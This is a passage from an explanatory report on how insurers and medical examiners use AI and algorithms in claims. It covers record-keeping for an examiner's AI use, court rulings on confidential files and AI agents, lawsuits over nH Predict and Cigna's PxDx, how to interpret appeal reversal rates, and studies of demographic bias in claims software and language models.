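- A list of the files the program received, with page counts. If it got 560 of Pruitt's 600 pages, the list will show that 40 were missing.
- Every prompt in full and in order, including the ones that led nowhere. If the vendor's background instructions are hidden, the examiner should ask for a copy and keep the reply.
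- Every output, including discarded drafts and repeat runs, so that others can see whether the examiner picked the most convenient one.
- A short note of what the examiner checked against the original records, and what that check changed.

The examiner should keep all this until the claim and any appeals are over, and turn off automatic deletion at the start. Mayer Brown advises lawyers to settle these points in their contract with the expert. The examiner can keep the log in the case file without volunteering it to everyone, and let the lawyers argue about who may see it.

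Medical records also limit which programs an examiner can use. In March 2026 a Kansas judge barred the parties in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* from putting any discovery material into public AI tools, though they could use closed ones. *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in the same federal district on December 2, extends the problem to AI agents, which can open files on their own. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential documents, and it reviewed an expert report. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge held that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it. Tillman had broken the court's confidentiality order because he hadn't first certified the safeguards it required. An examiner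 who gives an agent access to a folder of claim files could make the same mistake with every claimant in it. Each case should therefore have its own folder, and the examiner should read any confidentiality order before giving the agent access.

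## Whether claims-handling algorithms are biased against claimants

A claims-handling algorithm affects thousands of claims, and any single refusal may be correct, so bias can be seen only in the pattern of its decisions. By contrast, an examiner's prompts may reveal a slant in a single report. Critics and insurers also use "bias" to mean different things, and they often present evidence of one kind as proof of another.

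Some people who call a claims-handling algorithm biased mean that it makes more errors against claimants than in their favour. Others mean that people with similar injuries get different results because of their race, sex, age or type of disability. A third group means that the algorithm selects claims for close scrutiny based on how much the payer is likely to save.

A process can have one of these faults without the others. An insurer might use software to recheck only claims above $20,000. Even if every resulting refusal were correct, the insurer would never discover that it had underpaid Joanne Pruitt. Software could also rate injuries correctly on average while rating women's injuries two points too low and men's two points too high.

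| Kind of bias | What would show it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided error | Independent doctors recheck random samples of refusals and approvals | The share of appeals that succeed |
| Unequal treatment | Results for different groups with similar medical evidence, or the same file run twice with only the person's identity changed | A difference in refusal rates |
| Tilt toward costs | Records of who changed a setting and why, and refusal rates before and after for similar claims | The fact that the insurer saved money |

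### nH Predict

The best-known allegations concern nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. The program compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

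Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of doctors. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that Lokken's records show the fractures and that it didn't cover his care after refusing coverage, but denies nearly everything else.

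Potter also cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages. Even an accurate forecast can make a bad limit, because if 20 days is the median for patients like Lokken, half of them will need longer.

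UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. About 122 doctors make the refusals, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says nH Predict helps families plan for discharge and coordinators choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies.

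Review dates matter even if the doctors never look at the forecast. A patient with a 14-day forecast will probably face a review sooner than one with a 30-day forecast, and each review is another chance of a refusal, right or wrong. The threshold at eviCore worked similarly. UnitedHealth says the coordinators set the final schedule using their own clinical judgment, so the size of the effect depends on how often they depart from the suggested dates.

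The lawsuit may not settle whether the refusals were correct. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The patients could therefore win without proving that any refusal was medically wrong, or lose even if many were.

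That March 2026 order also required UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents about the program, but did not settle whether the program decides coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for asking the court to certify a class, which would let the named patients sue for everyone in their position. The case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have slipped, since a September *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on September 18.

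Humana faces a similar case in Kentucky over its use of nH Predict. In August 2025 the judge dismissed the claims based on state statutes but let four others go ahead, including breach of contract and fraud, according to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). The plaintiffs were due to seek class certification in June 2026 but told the court they needed more time, according to an *Order* (2026) in the case. No judge or jury in either case has found that the program wrongly denied anyone care.

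### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it will pay for a given test or treatment, and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software picks out bills that don't match. A doctor then signs the refusals. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

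At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The speed is strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading individual files, so a law requiring a human decision may achieve little. But it isn't evidence that the refusals were wrong. Their accuracy could depend almost entirely on whether the list Cigna matches claims against is medically sound, however long each match takes.

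Cigna called the resulting California lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, "baseless". The company said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. It also argued that the plaintiffs had pleaded no facts to show an unlawful scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

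In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd held that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna supported this argument with a sworn statement from one of its doctors. Such an argument is hard for patients to dispute, because a refusal letter may not mention the software and only the insurer knows which claims went through it.

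The case was still active in late August 2026, although Georgetown Law's docket shows an "order of dismissal" on August 13. The day before that order, the two sides had filed a *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which removed one plaintiff and left the claims of two others and the proposed class in place. It gives no reason for Abbas's departure and mentions no settlement. On August 24 the remaining parties asked the judge for about two more weeks to question a Cigna witness. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed October 29 for the class certification brief and noted an earlier order setting trial for November 30, 2027. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a parallel case over PxDx, *Snyder*, was under way in Connecticut.

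### The Senate report and the inspector general

The lawsuits contain allegations about particular programs. Two government bodies have looked at refusal rates across the big Medicare Advantage insurers, but neither measured what the software itself did.

The Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for their report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'* reports that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of advance requests for post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating its reviews during those years.

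The timing is suggestive, but the pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in those years and may be another explanation. The figures also cover inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The magistrate judge in the Lokken case accepted this after the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. A better test would compare insurers that adopted the program with similar insurers that didn't, before and after adoption.

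The staff also described a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use these predictions to correct bad refusals before sending them, or to refuse more often when a patient seems unlikely to appeal. The meeting doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare did either.

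All three insurers told the subcommittee that people made the final decisions to refuse care. But according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, the staff documented ways employees may have been pressured to follow the software's recommendations. In 2026 the two senators asked Humana which predictive tools it uses and how it keeps them from unduly influencing clinicians.

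Their letter relied on new figures from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 percent overall. NaviHealth, which handled half of the requests, refused 14 percent, while insurers that did the reviews themselves refused 11 percent and other contractors refused 9 percent.

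UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance requests in May 2023, 13 months before the sample. If that is true, the gap reflects naviHealth's staff, rules and mix of patients rather than nH Predict. An insurer can evidently refuse a lot of care without this algorithm, since UnitedHealth's highest refusal rates were in settings where it says it doesn't use the program at all: 73 percent for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

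Denial rates across care settings fit a bias toward cutting costs somewhat better. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers refused more than half of requests for the most expensive types of post-acute care. But hospitals may also request an expensive setting when a cheaper one would do, and Congress expected these plans to control costs. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check whether insurers decided differently for similar patients when the price of their care differed.

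### What a 90 percent reversal rate proves

The most quoted number in this debate, a "90 percent error rate" for nH Predict, comes from the Lokken complaint. As Potter explains, the plaintiffs alleged that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The complaint against Cigna also gives 0.2 percent for Cigna's policyholders, which suggests that the figure is a general estimate and not a count of nH Predict cases.

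Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests. Patients appeal 200 of the refusals and win 180 of those appeals. If each reversal corrects a mistake, the insurer made at least 180 mistakes, or 0.18 percent of its refusals. The other 20 appeals failed, and nobody has looked again at the remaining 99,800 refusals. If all of those were right, the error rate is 0.18 percent. If all were wrong, it is 99.98 percent. In general:

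lowest possible error rate = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed

highest possible error rate = 1 − (share appealed × share of appeals that fail)

The 90 percent figure would apply to all refusals only if people who appeal were typical of everyone the insurer refused. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases on average, though some people with excellent cases are too ill to appeal.

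Better data considerably raise the minimum estimate of wrongful refusals. Potter's figures cover all Medicare Advantage requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, or roughly 10 percent of all refusals. In the inspector general's sample of nursing facility requests, patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of refusals and won 95 percent of those appeals, or about 17 percent of all refusals.

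| Figures used | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Nursing facility requests, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

So if a reversal means the refusal was wrong, at least one in six of those nursing facility refusals was wrong. This is a serious finding about the insurers' process, and the rate is about 95 times the minimum error rate that the complaint's numbers support.

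However, a reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the refusal was wrong. A doctor may send in a missing scan with the appeal, in which case the refusal was reasonable given the papers the insurer had. An insurer may also give in to anyone who appeals because fighting costs more than paying. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing facility refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues. A company that always gave in would reverse 100 percent even if every refusal had been right, though it would then have to explain why it refused those claims in the first place. Insurers don't always give in. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, reports reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation of between 14 and 86 percent.

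A random audit avoids most of these problems. Suppose independent doctors recheck 400 randomly chosen refusals from the 99,800 that nobody appealed, using only the records the insurer had at the time, and find that 80 were wrong. The estimated error rate is then 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 24 percent. Adding the 180 known mistakes hardly changes the estimate. Before the audit, the error rate could have been almost anything, and a small team could narrow it to this range in a few weeks.

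The auditors should check approvals too, because wrongful refusals alone don't prove that the process is biased against patients. Suppose the insurer also approved 900,000 requests, and the doctors find that it should have refused 3 percent of them. It would then have made about 27,000 mistakes in patients' favour and 20,000 against them. It would have refused about 2 percent of the requests that qualified and approved about 25 percent of those that didn't. By that measure the process leans toward patients, although a fifth of its refusals are wrong and the mistaken approvals don't help the people it wrongly refused.

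Even this audit would measure the whole process, including the people involved. To isolate the software's effect, the insurer would have to handle a random share of requests without it and have the auditors check both groups.

### Race, sex and disability

The inspector general also found that the insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 percent of requests from everyone else. There may be a medical reason, since a nursing home already provides some care, and Medicare pays only for skilled care. Nursing home residents are also among the frailest patients in the system. The inspector general recommended finding out why the rates differ.

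A program can produce unequal results without using race or disability as an input. The standard example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, which the hospitals treated as a measure of need. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

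The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of referred patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of costs and health, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent. The finding is seven years old and is not evidence about current products. However, developers who train claims software on past payments can make the same mistake.

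In workers' compensation, a model that predicts recovery times could reinforce its own errors. A warehouse worker might need 20 weeks off, but if the insurer stops his cheques after 10 and he doesn't contest it because he can't find a lawyer, his file will look like a 10-week recovery. A model trained on such files will predict shorter recoveries for people like him, and adjusters who trust it will order IMEs sooner, which could lead to more early cut-offs. If workers who speak little English are less likely to find lawyers, the model will shorten their forecasts most, even if its data doesn't include language.

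*Huskey v. State Farm* is closer to claims handling, though it concerns damaged homes. Black homeowners sued in Illinois in December 2022, alleging that State Farm's fraud-detection software subjected their claims to more suspicion and delay. They relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black customers were 39 percent more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. In 2023 the judge dismissed part of the case but let a claim of discriminatory effect under the Fair Housing Act go forward, finding only that the allegation was plausible. The survey can't show whether software, adjusters or differences between the claims caused the gap.

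Researchers can test language models more directly by changing only the description of the patient. Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real. They ran each case in 32 versions, with and without labels such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. They suggested mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate.

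If an assistant brings up anxiety or depression more readily for one claimant than for another with the same back scan findings, an examiner may attribute less of the first claimant's pain to the injury, and that claimant could lose money.

Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) tested summarizing, the task that examiners and adjusters most often give to AI. Rickman took real care records of 617 older people in London, swapped the sex of the person described, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women with otherwise identical records. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. If a summary makes a woman sound more capable than her records do, she could be denied a benefit that depends on what she can't do. Both companies have since replaced these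 models, but the study still shows that two products can produce very different results on the same task, and that a buyer can check for this bias by changing the sex of the person in a record and comparing the summaries.

The paired test for allegiance could easily include this check. The testers would keep the instruction the same and run Pruitt's file as Joanne and as John, at 47 and at 62, with and without a note of an old psychiatric diagnosis. The psychiatric version needs care because the diagnosis may be relevant to some questions, but the summary of how far she can bend shouldn't change.

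### Disability benefits and workers' compensation

Little of this evidence concerns the disputes that IME doctors are hired for. The lawsuits and the inspector general's figures are about health insurance, where the question is whether a treatment is necessary. An injury claim also raises questions of cause, ability to work and permanent impairment. The right answers to these are harder to agree on, so an audit would need several doctors to review each file.

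Public agencies provide some closer examples. In 2016 Arkansas started using an algorithm to set weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, replacing much of nurses' discretion. Many people lost hours. A lawsuit revealed that the state's software had miscounted cerebral palsy, which mostly gave people with the condition too few hours. The coding mistake caused both lopsided error and unequal treatment by type of disability, apparently without anyone intending it. A judge stopped the scheme in 2018 because the state hadn't given proper public notice of the change, not because of the mistake.

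Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In an internal assessment from February 2024, the department found statistically significant differences in results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian published the finding that December, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document. The department replied that a member of staff always makes the final decision. The assessment did not cover medical decisions about who counts as disabled, but a wrongly flagged claimant may wait longer for money.

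The US Social Security Administration uses prediction in a less risky way. For well over a decade, a model has picked out disability applications that the agency will very likely approve, so that staff can decide them quickly. Applicants with low scores join the ordinary queue. The model can still favour people with thorough medical records, who tend to have regular doctors, but its mistakes delay other applicants' decisions without denying them the benefit. An insurer could apply the same rule to claims software, using it to speed up payments but not to select people for independent medical examinations.

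The most relevant precedent in private disability insurance involved human reviewers. In 2004 Unum, the largest American disability insurer, settled with regulators from nearly every state over its claims practices. It paid a $15 million fine and agreed to reopen more than 200,000 refused claims if the claimants asked. This went much further than an appeals process, but because claimants still had to request a review, regulators couldn't use the results to estimate the error rate among those who didn't. To estimate that rate for an insurer's software today, a regulator would have to review a random sample of files.

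### Consistent software and unfair results

Some evidence supports the vendors' claim that human adjusters are inconsistent. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an experiment at an insurance company in which adjusters valued the same claims. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43 percent, while executives had expected about 10 or 15 percent. If Pruitt's claim is worth about $50,000, the choice of adjuster could easily change the offer by $20,000.

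The book separates two sources of error. Bias is the average error, noise is the scatter around the average, and together they make up the total:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right offer for injuries like Pruitt's is $50,000. A group of adjusters offers that amount on average, with a standard deviation of $15,000, while software always offers $42,000. The software is more accurate because its error is always $8,000, which is smaller than the adjusters' typical error. But across 1,000 claims, the adjusters' errors roughly cancel out, while the software saves the insurer $8 million at the claimants' expense. The insurer can therefore truthfully advertise the software as more accurate and consistent even though it underpays every claimant.

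The $8,000 gap would at least be easy to correct in the software once someone had measured it, much easier than retraining hundreds of inconsistent adjusters. That is a good reason to prefer software, as long as someone outside the insurer is allowed to measure the gap.

State regulators have started to ask insurers for this kind of information. The NAIC has developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to ask insurers how much AI they use, how they supervise it, what their high-risk systems do and what data go into those systems. Twelve states signed up for a pilot in 2026, and the NAIC planned to consider a revised version at its November meeting. The questionnaires can show whether an insurer tests its software for bias, but they rely on the insurer's own answers and don't replace rechecking a sample of claims. They may also miss many injured workers,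 because large employers often pay workers' compensation themselves instead of buying insurance.

The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on every request for advance approval in Medicare Advantage, including the type of service and the contractor that reviewed it. CMS did not clearly accept or reject the inspector general's recommendations. The data could help analysts spot a contractor that refuses far more requests than its competitors. To separate an algorithm's effect from that of the people using it, analysts would also need to know whether software scored each request and what threshold it used.
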